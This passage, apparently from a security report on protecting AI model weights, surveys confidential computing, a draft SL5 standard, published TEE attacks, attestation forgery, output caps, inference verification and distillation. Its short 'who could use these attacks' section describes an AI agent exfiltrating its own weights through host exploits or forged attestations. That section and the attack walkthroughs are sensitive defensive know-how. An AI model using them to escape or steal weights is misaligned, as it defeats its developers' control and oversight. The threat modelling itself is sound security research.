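The previous generation of chips did worse in at least one test. Schambach and colleagues ran the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on a single H200 and report a throughput overhead of 63 per cent with one request at a time and 35 per cent with 64 at once. They probably mean that the unprotected machine was that much faster, because the delay between tokens also grew by about 35 per cent in the larger batch. If so, protection reduced output by 39 per cent with one request and by 26 per cent with 64. These losses are close to what Asad and Grunseid found for a similar-sized model with standard software, so the apparent progress since then may be due as much to better software as to better chips.

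### Products, designs and announcements

The basic components are established products. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered confidential computing in their clouds. To install NVIDIA's eight-accelerator Hopper mode, buyers can consult published lists of supported processors, drivers and operating systems.

There is much less evidence that anyone uses these components to protect a valuable model on somebody else's machine. Red Hat cites Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an existing service, but it runs the model in Microsoft's own cloud. Red Hat's work with the open-source project Tinfoil is closer to protecting a model on somebody else's machine. The model's owner encrypts the weights in a standard software package, and the machine receives the key only after both the owner and the user have verified the machine. Red Hat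 calls this work exploratory and says it is not part of a supported product.

NVIDIA's seven-step procedure is part of a reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to build from. The architecture names more than a dozen partners, including Red Hat, Intel, Dell, Cisco and OPAQUE Systems. The list shows commercial interest, but not that any developer has entrusted its best weights to the system. Microsoft's guidance names no product or customer.

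Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is also a design. It does not say that Anthropic runs Claude this way, and it leaves out training and the security of the links between accelerators, which are essential for any model too large for a single accelerator, including the 1 TB example. The paper is more useful as a statement of what a leading developer would want. For a model that needs SL4 or SL5, it cites RAND's requirements that the TEE resist physical attack, that the key be generated and kept inside it, and that auditors approve all the code that runs there. An accelerator sold without any promise against physical attack does not meet the first requirement, so the market already falls short of RAND's levels at SL4.

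### Measured against the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard lists the security features an accelerator should have before it handles the most sensitive weights. The table compares NVIDIA's current products with this list. The assessments of memory isolation, code checking, physical attack and combined operations come from Thiergart and colleagues. The rest are inferences from the product descriptions.

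| Requirement for the accelerator | Available now? |
|---|---|
| An identity fixed in hardware, and signed reports of its state | Yes |
| Firmware checked at start-up | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, on Blackwell within one server |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls | No, Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE |
| Verification of all code, including individual operations | Only with the help of the main processor's TEE |
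| Weights decrypted only inside the accelerator | No, the main processor's TEE handles them first |
| Protection against physical attack on the chip and its memory | Not promised |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | No |

Four of the gaps involve the main processor or the commands it may send to the accelerator. Blackwell depends on an Intel or AMD TEE to keep the host out, so an attacker who defeats that TEE can get the weights without attacking the accelerator. The owner of the weights therefore has to trust two manufacturers and the software inside the virtual machine.

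Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor would pass along encrypted data it could not read, and would not need a TEE. Ascend-CC, the research design for Huawei's accelerators, takes this approach, but customers cannot order it. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as one of two promising directions.

The last row of the table describes a subtler problem. An accelerator runs a model as a series of small operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers or copying a result to the output. Each operation may be signed, approved and harmless by itself, but whoever controls the order and the inputs may be able to combine them to read out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

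An attacker could copy the weights using ordinary multiplication. Suppose one of the model's tables has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The accelerator is supposed to multiply tables like this by lists of numbers. If the attacker supplies a list with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the result is the first row of the table. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second row, and 10,000 multiplications give all 100 million weights. At that rate, copying the example model's trillion weights would take 100 million multiplications, which is little work for an accelerator. The attacker would also need to send each result straight to the output, so a defence has to prevent that step.

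One defence is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations, as Ascend-CC does. The other is to merge many small operations into a single large one, check that it cannot leak the weights alone or combined with others, and allow nothing else to run. Thiergart and colleagues note that a company could do this without waiting for a chip maker, although its own software might become more complicated. Running a finished model repeats the same sequence of operations, so either defence looks feasible there. Research is harder because people studying a model's inner workings need to examine its intermediate values in unplanned ways. The draft lists as an open question whether both methods are feasible for such research and for training.

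Closing most of the other gaps requires new chips. The draft advises AI companies to write these features into their purchase contracts and to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add them once the design has gone to the factory. It also tells buyers to test a sample of the accelerators they receive, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft also leaves open whether accelerators that meet all the requirements will arrive in time for the 2028 or 2029 target.

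## Have these protections survived attack?

Since late 2024, researchers have broken several of these protections on Intel and AMD server processors, reading memory that a TEE was supposed to protect and stealing the keys that sign attestations. Some of these attacks require physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, while others require only administrator control of the machine. None of the attacks described here took a commercial model's weights, but a thief with a stolen attestation key could request and receive them.

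### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, so data travels to and from the processor over exposed wiring. TEEs encrypt the data before it leaves the processor, but four recent attacks get around that encryption.

The BadRAM attack (2024) targeted AMD's SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an altered memory module reported twice its real capacity, which let the attacker reach protected data through a second address. Some attacks of this kind need only software. AMD has since introduced partial mitigations.

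Battering RAM (2025) evades start-up checks for such false addresses. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. It behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting data later. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack affects all systems that use DDR4, an older generation of memory, and defeats both SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, although Intel says an encryption feature on some of its processors can add protection.

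WireTap (2025), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only watches the traffic. It works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled bytes. If the data has few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary that matches scrambled bytes to those values. Intel accepts that both WireTap and Battering RAM can expose SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

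In *TEE.fail*, announced in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. They say hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with fully updated firmware, and could then sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data on the memory bus.

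The underlying weakness is deterministic encryption, which Intel adopted so that SGX could protect up to 1 TB of memory on servers. The stronger encryption that SGX had used on personal computers covered at most 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

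### Attacks through software

Makers can usually fix flaws that attackers exploit through software. Shen and Qin list several in AMD's processors, including EntrySign, which let an attacker load unauthorised microcode (the low-level instructions that control the processor). AMD responded with updates that have higher version numbers. The owner of the weights can therefore ask a machine for an attestation and withhold the weights if it has not installed the update.

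This defence works only if a machine cannot misreport its firmware version. AMD tries to ensure this by deriving each attestation key from a secret root seed in the chip. The chip repeatedly puts the seed through a one-way calculation, and newer firmware gets the result after fewer rounds. In a simplified example, version 20 gets the result after 235 rounds and version 10 after 245. Version 20 could run ten more rounds to work out version 10's secret, but version 10 cannot reverse the calculation to find version 20's. Someone who takes over a machine running old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report stating that it runs the new version.

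Shen and Qin broke this scheme by extracting the root seed, from which they could derive the key for every version. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. It combines an old flaw in how the chip loads firmware with missing write protection on the chip's permanent storage. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but can get both remotely through the server's management module.

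AMD published a security brief about the first flaw in May 2026. It replied that the second needed no action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD disclosed in 2021. That reasoning is weak, because the attacker chooses which firmware to install, so a newer version doesn't help, and the versioned keys were supposed to make old flaws harmless. Shen and Qin suggest several remedies, but the main ones require changes to the hardware or to code fixed in the chip at manufacture. An owner who wants to be safe now could refuse to send weights to Milan machines.

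NVIDIA's accelerators have had less public scrutiny, partly because much of their security firmware is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied confidential mode on an H100 by monitoring the software around it. They examined six routes for data between the processor and the accelerator. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the host could see some accompanying labels and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of a transfer could also reveal its size. The researchers could not determine whether protection was complete on the route that ordinary AI programs use, because the software was closed-source.

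They also tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the accelerator's main control area from the host. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a value other than zero or an error, and NVIDIA does not publish what most such positions do. None of these findings amounts to a theft of weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA. But the study covers only one accelerator of an older generation, so it offers only modest reassurance about the multi-accelerator systems that a 1 TB model needs.

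| Attack or study | Products | Access needed | What it exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Altered memory module; software in some cases | Protected memory | Partial mitigations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Interposer | Protected memory; SGX attestation keys | Out of scope; no update can fix it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Interposer | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope |
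| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| Shen and Qin | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | Root seed for attestation keys | AMD sees no need for further action |
| Gu and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 | Control of the host | Command labels, transfer sizes | Reported to NVIDIA |

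### What a thief can do with an attestation key

Reading part of a machine's memory is a poor way to steal a terabyte of weights, because the attacker gets only what is stored in that part. The TEE.fail equipment could watch only one memory channel at a time, on servers that have at least 16. The dictionary method also needs data with few possible values, and weights are probably too varied for it. But an attestation key is only a few dozen bytes long, and an attacker who steals one can use it to get access to the whole file.

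In the earlier example, a developer lets customers download the encrypted 1 TB model and releases the decryption key after attestation. A dishonest customer buys a second-hand Intel server and extracts its attestation key. That server has never held anyone's weights, so no one is monitoring it and the extraction sets off no alarm.

The customer then contacts the key service from a computer without a TEE. The service sends a fresh random number. The customer forges a report that the approved loader is running inside TDX, adds the random number and a temporary public key, and signs the report with the stolen key. The attestation service finds a valid signature and the expected fingerprints, so it approves the request unless somebody has discovered the theft and revoked the certificate. The key service then encrypts the model's key for the customer's computer, which decrypts the entire file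 and can save it to any disk.

Chuang and colleagues also got around the accelerator's own check. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran their programs without any TEE protection. They did not need to extract NVIDIA's device identity key. The system relied on the processor's report to establish what was running, so once that report was false, the accelerator's genuine signature proved very little.

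The same trick would undermine an authorised transfer between two data centres. If the approval service admits any device with a valid attestation, device A would encrypt the weights correctly and send them to an impostor, and the service would log one more approved copy. The other protections described so far would not prevent this, even if they worked as designed, because they all depend on the attestation signature. The impostor has no guarantee processor to enforce the export rule, so its owner could make any number of further copies and later send a false signed statement that the model had been deleted.

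Sharing a secret between machines similarly increases the damage from a single break-in. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps one master key inside SGX on every validating machine. Breaking into one machine was enough to get the key for the whole network. A developer who encrypted every customer's copy of the weights with the same key would run the same risk.

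### Who could use these attacks

The **operator who owns the machine** can use all of these attacks. They can fit an interposer without interruption, replace firmware and choose which processor to buy. Confidential computing was meant to add the most protection against this attacker.

An **outside intruder** can benefit from a physical attack without entering the target's data centre, because a key taken from a machine bought elsewhere may pass the same check. The intruder still has to obtain the encrypted weights and pose as a recipient the owner expects. An intruder who has taken over a server's management module could also use the attack on Milan.

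An insider with access to the server room could add an interposer during a repair. Rules that require two people to be present make this harder, but they do not apply to a server at the insider's home.

**The model itself** is limited to software attacks unless it persuades a person to help. An agent with administrator rights over a Milan server could in principle use Shen and Qin's published attack code. The attack requires restarting the machine, which anyone monitoring the server would probably notice. An agent that obtained a key from someone else's physical attack could forge attestations without physical access to any hardware.

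### Whose job is it to guard the server?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, but says the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Keysight notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, so the companies did not add this exclusion in response to the research.

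There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks from what a TEE is designed to stop. A TEE is still valuable if it keeps out a hacker with full control of the operating system. Cloud companies have guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. Stronger memory encryption would also raise costs for every customer, including the many who trust their cloud company.

Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use server TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting the operator, even though these TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. Some blockchain networks accept any machine that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news report on TEE.fail, attributes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" to the companies that use TEEs.

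For model weights, how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on where the machine is. If a developer rents servers from a large cloud company, the company's guards and procedures can reduce the remaining risk. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the developer is trying to keep out the same party that has physical access. In that case the critics are right, because the exclusion removes the main reason for using a TEE.

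NVIDIA's confidential mode also needs an Intel or AMD TEE, whose maker promises less protection against physical attacks than NVIDIA does. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers with physical access to the host, who may watch the PCIe link or remove an accelerator, and excludes only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package to probe inside. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks more generally. A developer who read only NVIDIA's documents could easily overestimate the protection.

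### Accelerators, containers and location checks

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that, like the Ascend-CC design, protect weights without relying on the host processor. This would have removed the target of all four memory attacks, because the host processor would handle only encrypted weights and its attestation key would not unlock them. The accelerator's own memory is stacked inside the chip's package, with no socket for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say probing it would be technically difficult and would probably ruin the chip.

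Better packaging does not protect an accelerator from every physical attack. Shen and Qin describe earlier work that disturbed the supply voltage of three generations of AMD processors and exposed the root secrets stored inside the chip. An independent accelerator would also concentrate all the trust in one manufacturer's firmware, so making that firmware available for inspection would be an important part of this remedy.

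A tamper-responsive container around the whole server could detect someone fitting an interposer, but it protects only the keys inside it. If the same model of processor is also sold without a container, an attacker can extract a key from one of those and use it to pass off an unsealed machine as sealed. The owner's check must therefore distinguish sealed machines from unsealed ones, for example by accepting only identity keys that the container's maker has registered. A container also would not stop an attack like Shen and Qin's, which comes through the management connection, unless the interlock controlled firmware updates.

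Since TEE.fail, some operators of TEE-based services have turned to checking machines' locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is one proposal for assuring customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. Such checks are meant to reject a machine in somebody's basement even if its attestation looks valid. The evidence of location must not depend on the stolen attestation key, or the attacker could forge that too. Location checks are of little use when the attacker is the data centre's operator or a government that has seized the building.

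Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the owner lists the individual processors that may receive secrets. This is the most useful measure available now. An attacker then needs a key from a machine on the list, rather than from any accepted processor in the world, and the owner can choose machines in well-guarded buildings. The measure suits a developer with a few hundred known servers much better than an open network that anyone may join. If the server is on a customer's premises, however, the potential thief already has a listed processor.

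### Scattering the weights

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) instead try to make stolen memory harder to interpret. They observe that AI software stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of an accelerator's memory reveals where each layer begins and what shape its tables have. They cite earlier attacks that reconstructed a model from unencrypted PCIe traffic or copied accelerator memory during idle moments on the link without interrupting the model's work.

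The software has three parts. One shapes traffic on the PCIe link to slow an attacker's extraction of data. Another shuffles weights within and between layers. The last scatters the weights across the accelerator's physical memory and restricts access to the only record of where they are, while the model's own program still sees them in their usual order.

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM into PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used AI programs. They tested it on LLaMA and Qwen models spread over several accelerators, against eavesdropping on the PCIe link and copying of accelerator memory. They report near-native speed and strong resistance to both attacks. They argue against relying on confidential computing alone, citing overheads of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. That comparison slightly favours CloakLM, since Asad and Grunseid measured overheads of only 1 to 3 per cent for running large models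 on well-configured Blackwell servers.

CloakLM would add the most protection where accelerator memory is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the H100's memory is unencrypted and Blackwell's B100 adds encryption. Jain and colleagues say NVIDIA's confidential mode controls access to the memory but leaves the weights readable there on both generations. If they are right, scattering gives some protection against a probe that the firewall cannot stop. If Blackwell encrypts the memory, CloakLM is more useful on older chips and on accelerators without a confidential mode.

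Scattering the weights protects them much less than encryption does, because a stolen copy still contains them and the thief can spend months trying to reassemble them. If the software moved the weights in 2 MB pieces, for example, the 1 TB model would have 500,000 pieces. Nobody could try every order, but an attacker who knew the architecture might find patterns that show which pieces belong together. The accelerator also needs the map to run the model, and anyone who copies the map can undo the scattering.

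Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They do not claim to stop an attacker who controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) or the firmware, so their claims do not cover most operators who own the machine. CloakLM is better suited to keeping out another tenant of the same data centre, or someone who has copied an accelerator's memory but has no access to the software running on it.

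## What can still get out through permitted channels?

Even if every protection described so far worked perfectly, data would still leave, because any useful model has to send out answers, including one in a secure weight module. An attacker could hide pieces of the weights file in the answers or use the answers to train an imitation. The owner cannot close this channel, but can try to limit how much data passes through it or check what that data contains.

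### The Weight Enclave

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues narrows the channel at the edge of the Weight Enclave, which is inside a larger protected network with no internet connection. The enclave holds the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its inner workings. Everything else, including experiments that AI models carry out, stays in the larger network. Accelerators in the enclave may run only code that the organisation has signed.

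Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can flow out. If the cable's own hardware can't send more than 10 kilobits per second, for example, that limit holds no matter who controls the computers at either end. A limit set in software would fail if an attacker took over that software.

Under the draft, each organisation would set the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The draft lists the specific thresholds as an open question. It assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they are not.

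Everything that leaves the enclave uses up the same allowance, presumably including error logs and monitoring data. The draft suggests several ways to save capacity. An organisation can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or summarise results before sending them out. It can remove the model's "thinking" tokens, the working a reasoning model writes before its answer. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

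Each enclave must be in a single building or site, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. An organisation may have several enclaves, but this weakens the cap if each holds a copy of the same model. An attacker inside four enclaves could take a different quarter of the file from each and finish in a quarter of the time. The organisation would therefore have to divide one total allowance between its enclaves.

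**Physical media** carry any authorised transfer that is too large for the outbound limit. To copy the 1 TB model to a second enclave, staff would write the encrypted file to a disk and take it there. If the trip takes 24 hours, the average transfer rate is 93 megabits per second, far higher than the capped link's. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" without describing them, although it separately requires two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models. Under this procedure, sending a large file would be a deliberate act that several people know about. Training across several sites would also be much harder.

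The disk's 32-byte (256-bit) key can be sent separately, and would pass through a 10 kbit/s link in about 0.03 seconds. This is convenient for the owner, but it also means the cap gives almost no protection to an encrypted copy that is already outside, since a thief who steals the disk in transit needs only the key. The draft therefore calls for accelerators to keep their keys in a dedicated store that the host computer cannot read.

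Ordinary traffic between sites in the larger network may use encrypted links, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. The draft leaves open whether a long-distance network link could ever be safe enough for large transfers, because even several such devices might not keep out the most capable states.

### How long a terabyte takes

The 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits, and dividing this by the outbound rate gives the shortest time in which the file could leave. A language model's outbound rate depends on how many tokens it sends per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts each token as about 17 bits, because choosing one item from a vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys that much information. A service that sends 100,000 tokens per second therefore has a maximum outbound rate of 1.7 megabits per second.

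This is an upper bound because it treats every token as equally likely, and ordinary language is much more predictable. Answers that used all 17 bits to carry weights would look like random words, so the times in the table assume that nobody checks the outgoing text.

| Outbound rate | Time for the 1 TB file | Time if a thief compresses it sevenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
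| 1.7 Mbit/s (100,000 tokens per second) | 54 days | 8 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 3.6 years |

The last column is based on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that a thief can compress a model much further than a company that has to run it, because the company needs a version that works immediately, while the thief can repair the damage later with further training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a seventh of the one byte per weight in the running example. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data, the model had lost 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

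Nobody knows whether a trillion-weight model would compress as well. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress even better, with a 70-billion-weight model shrinking by a factor of up to 160. But they got that figure by measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not by testing a restored model. An owner setting a limit should probably allow for at least sevenfold compression, and more if the model has to stay secret for many years.

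Compression also gives the defender less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is, for illustration, 1 per cent, a thief who needs 93 days has about a 39 per cent chance of finishing undetected, compared with 88 per cent for a thief who needs 13 days.

The researchers also tested defences built into the weights. One makes the weights harder to compress. Another is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that helps the owner trace a stolen copy. They consider the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and fairly robust, but it cannot get the model back.

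### Why a limit suits internal use better

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for such limits, suggested that a cap might stop a thief who controlled every server running the model, while still letting customers use the model. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, some upload caps are already in use as part of the security measures that Anthropic calls ASL-3.

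A cap on outgoing data cannot be lower than the legitimate traffic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post about the work of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates very roughly that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text per day. A cap at that level would let an attacker send out a 1 TB model in one day. However, the estimate counts a trillion tokens of two bytes each as 500 GB, when they come to 2 TB. Correcting this error raises the estimate to 4 TB per day and shortens the time needed to steal the model to six hours.

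One reader of the post suggested that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that a leading model is also 1 to 10 TB in size. Stealing a model would then take between 2.4 hours and 10 days. Serving images, voice and video would shorten this time, because they need much more outbound capacity than text.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole channel. Every customer request would then fail, and somebody would surely notice if that lasted 24 hours. A cautious thief would have to use spare capacity or a small share of the traffic. If the cap is 1 TB per day and the thief uses 1 per cent of it, the 1 TB file would take 100 days to copy. For a public service, the cap therefore does more to prevent a sudden theft than a slow one.

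A company could lower the cap on outgoing data by compressing answers before they leave and restoring them outside. Text compresses well when a language model predicts each next token, because only the tokens it predicts poorly need many bits. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used small models adapted to particular subjects to compress chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size without losing any text. At that rate, weights that could have been sent out in one day would take about ten or eleven. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly before compression reduced maths and coding answers to about 3 per cent, but users would then see different wording.

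In a much more extreme method, a small model outside drafts an answer and revises it after ten yes-or-no hints from the large model, which total only 10 bits. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Much of the improvement on the easier tests came from the small model rechecking its own work. The post says the method is not ready for production.

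A company's internal use of a model can need much less capacity. If 1,000 researchers each receive 10,000 tokens per hour, the total is about 47 kbit/s, and the 1 TB file would take more than five years to leave at that rate. But the draft SL5 standard is mainly for companies close to automating their AI research, where agents may produce far more text and code than people could read. If much of that output has to cross the boundary, the cap will have to rise. The limit can therefore work only if systems that use a lot of data stay inside the enclave, as the draft advises.

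Even a low cap does little to protect small secrets. Many companies specialise a public model for a task by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter may be the only part worth stealing. The post takes 100 MB as a typical adapter size. An office that sends out 1 GB per day would take 2.4 hours to send that much. Under the enclave's cap, it would take 13 minutes at 1 Mbit/s and 22 hours at 10 kbit/s. For a large model, by contrast, Brown and colleagues assume that part of the file is worth far less than the whole.

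### Checking whether the answers are genuine

A cap limits how much data leaves. The owner can also check whether each answer is what the model should have produced. The serving software chooses each token from the model's probabilities using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who reruns the same model with the same prompt and seed should get the same tokens. If the server has changed some tokens to carry hidden data, the rerun can reveal the changes.

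Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, build a defence on this idea. It has three stages:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. An isolated server, running a trusted copy of the model, checks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. The security team investigates any answers that differ too much from the rerun.

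Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it. A model normally has to produce tokens one at a time, but the checker already has the whole answer and can process every position at once. The researchers estimate that this gets three to five times as much work out of the same hardware, and more for long texts. Checking a small random sample of messages can also be enough. A service that sends out 1 TB per day in 2 KB messages produces 500 million messages a day. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, a random sample of 100,000, or 0.02 per cent of the day's traffic, would include about 1,000 messages with hidden data.

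Even without tampering, a rerun does not match the original output perfectly, because accelerators round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. These tiny differences occasionally change which of two closely matched tokens the software picks. In the researchers' experiments, this could affect about 2 per cent of tokens. The checker therefore estimates how likely rounding is to explain each mismatch. If rounding is an unlikely explanation, the checker labels the token "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices and "dangerous" if it did not.

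The researchers then work out how much an attacker could hide in the tokens that the checker would accept. If it would accept only one token at a position, the attacker can hide nothing there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. Adding this up over all positions gives a limit that applies whatever code the attacker uses.

The tests used models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights and 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5 per cent of what the channel could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. A theft through the service that sends 100,000 tokens per second would take about 30 years instead of 54 days. A theft through a public service that sends 1 TB per day would take more than 200 days instead of one, though a thief who could compress the file sevenfold might need only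 about a month.

The result holds only if the log and the checking server are intact and the attacker cannot predict which answers will be sampled. The checking server holds its own copy of the weights, so it needs as much protection as any other server that holds one. The method does not cover theft by other routes, or cases where the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour. The researchers say it is unclear how much an attacker could gain by choosing the prompts.

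The paper gives the false-alarm rate once as 10^-2 and elsewhere as 10^-2 per cent, so the number of false alarms is uncertain. If the rate applies to each token and the service checked all 100,000 tokens per second, the first figure would mean 1,000 false alarms per second and the second 10. Either is far too many for people to investigate one by one, so the security team needs a rule for combining weak evidence from many answers.

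Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) provide such a rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches. They count separately the mismatches where the correct token had a clear lead, since rounding is less likely to explain those. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at one. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above one if the answer contains more mismatches than expected, and by one or less otherwise.

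For honest traffic, the score behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a game that is fair or slightly unfavourable. However long the game lasts, the gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200. The monitor sounds the alarm at a score of 200, so honest traffic has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever triggering it. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurements raises the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and serving software resemble those in the initial measurements, so a software update may require new measurements.

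The researchers tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. It raised no false alarms. It caught every stream from attackers who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. When the attacker knew the seed, results varied widely by model. The monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.0258 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none at 0.0304 bits on Qwen3-30B-A3B and only 1.7 per cent at 0.0464 bits on OLMoE-1B-7B. Honest mismatches were more common on the last two models, which made dishonest ones harder to spot. Keeping the seed secret from the server would help, but the server normally needs it to choose tokens.

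They also compared their monitor with a simple version of the 2025 method that sounds an alarm at the first dangerous token. That version raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of the harmless streams and caught none of the streams from the attacker who lacked the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 2025 paper deliberately left open how to combine the evidence, but it shows that a useful score for each token is not enough to make a usable alarm.

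The leaks the monitor missed are slow. At 0.0464 bits per token, the service that sends 100,000 tokens per second would take about 55 years to leak 1 TB, or about eight years with sevenfold compression. But a 32-byte key would take only about 5,500 tokens, or about 18 answers of 300 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates still allow the theft of small secrets.

### Learning a model from its answers

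Output caps and output checks are designed to stop the weights from leaving, so neither prevents distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation model on the original model's answers. Those answers are genuine, so they pass a check that reruns the model.

The amount of data is also small. A billion tokens of answers, at 17 bits per token, come to about 2.1 GB, or 0.2 per cent of the 1 TB file. The service that sends 100,000 tokens per second produces a billion in under three hours, and a customer who received 1 per cent of its output would have a billion in less than 12 days. A cap low enough to prevent this would make the service useless to most customers.

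The rival has to pay for the answers and for training the new model. If the service charged $10 per million output tokens, for example, a billion tokens would cost $10,000. This is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model from scratch, but the rival also needs a capable model to start from and enough accelerators to train it.

Brown and colleagues write that models distilled through questions alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. The new model learns mainly from the questions the rival thought to ask, whereas the stolen file contains everything the original learned. The difference may not matter much to a rival who wants only one skill, such as writing code in a particular style.

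**Extraction** is an attempt to recover some of a model's actual weights through its API, the interface that customers' programs use to send it questions. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2016 that recovered every weight of a very simple model this way, and work from 2024 that recovered the final layer of a language model without any training. That layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token, so it is the layer most directly exposed to outsiders.

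A final layer with 100,000 rows, one for each token, and 10,000 columns would contain a billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of those in the running example. This layer could reveal something about the architecture, but nobody could run the model with it alone. Extraction is therefore a much smaller threat to a large model than theft of the file. Distillation is a serious commercial threat even though it copies no weights.

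### What the defences do to honest users

A company can **restrict the outputs** by returning only the text of an answer, without the probability of each token. This is a good defence against extraction because it leaves an outsider with much less data for calculating the weights. It is a weaker defence against distillation because the text is enough to train another model. Customers also lose the use of the probabilities, which can help them find low-confidence answers and send them to a person for checking.

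Hiding the model's thinking tokens protects better against distillation, because a rival can then copy the model's conclusions but not its reasoning. It also saves outbound capacity, which is why the draft SL5 standard recommends it for the enclave. But honest users lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong.

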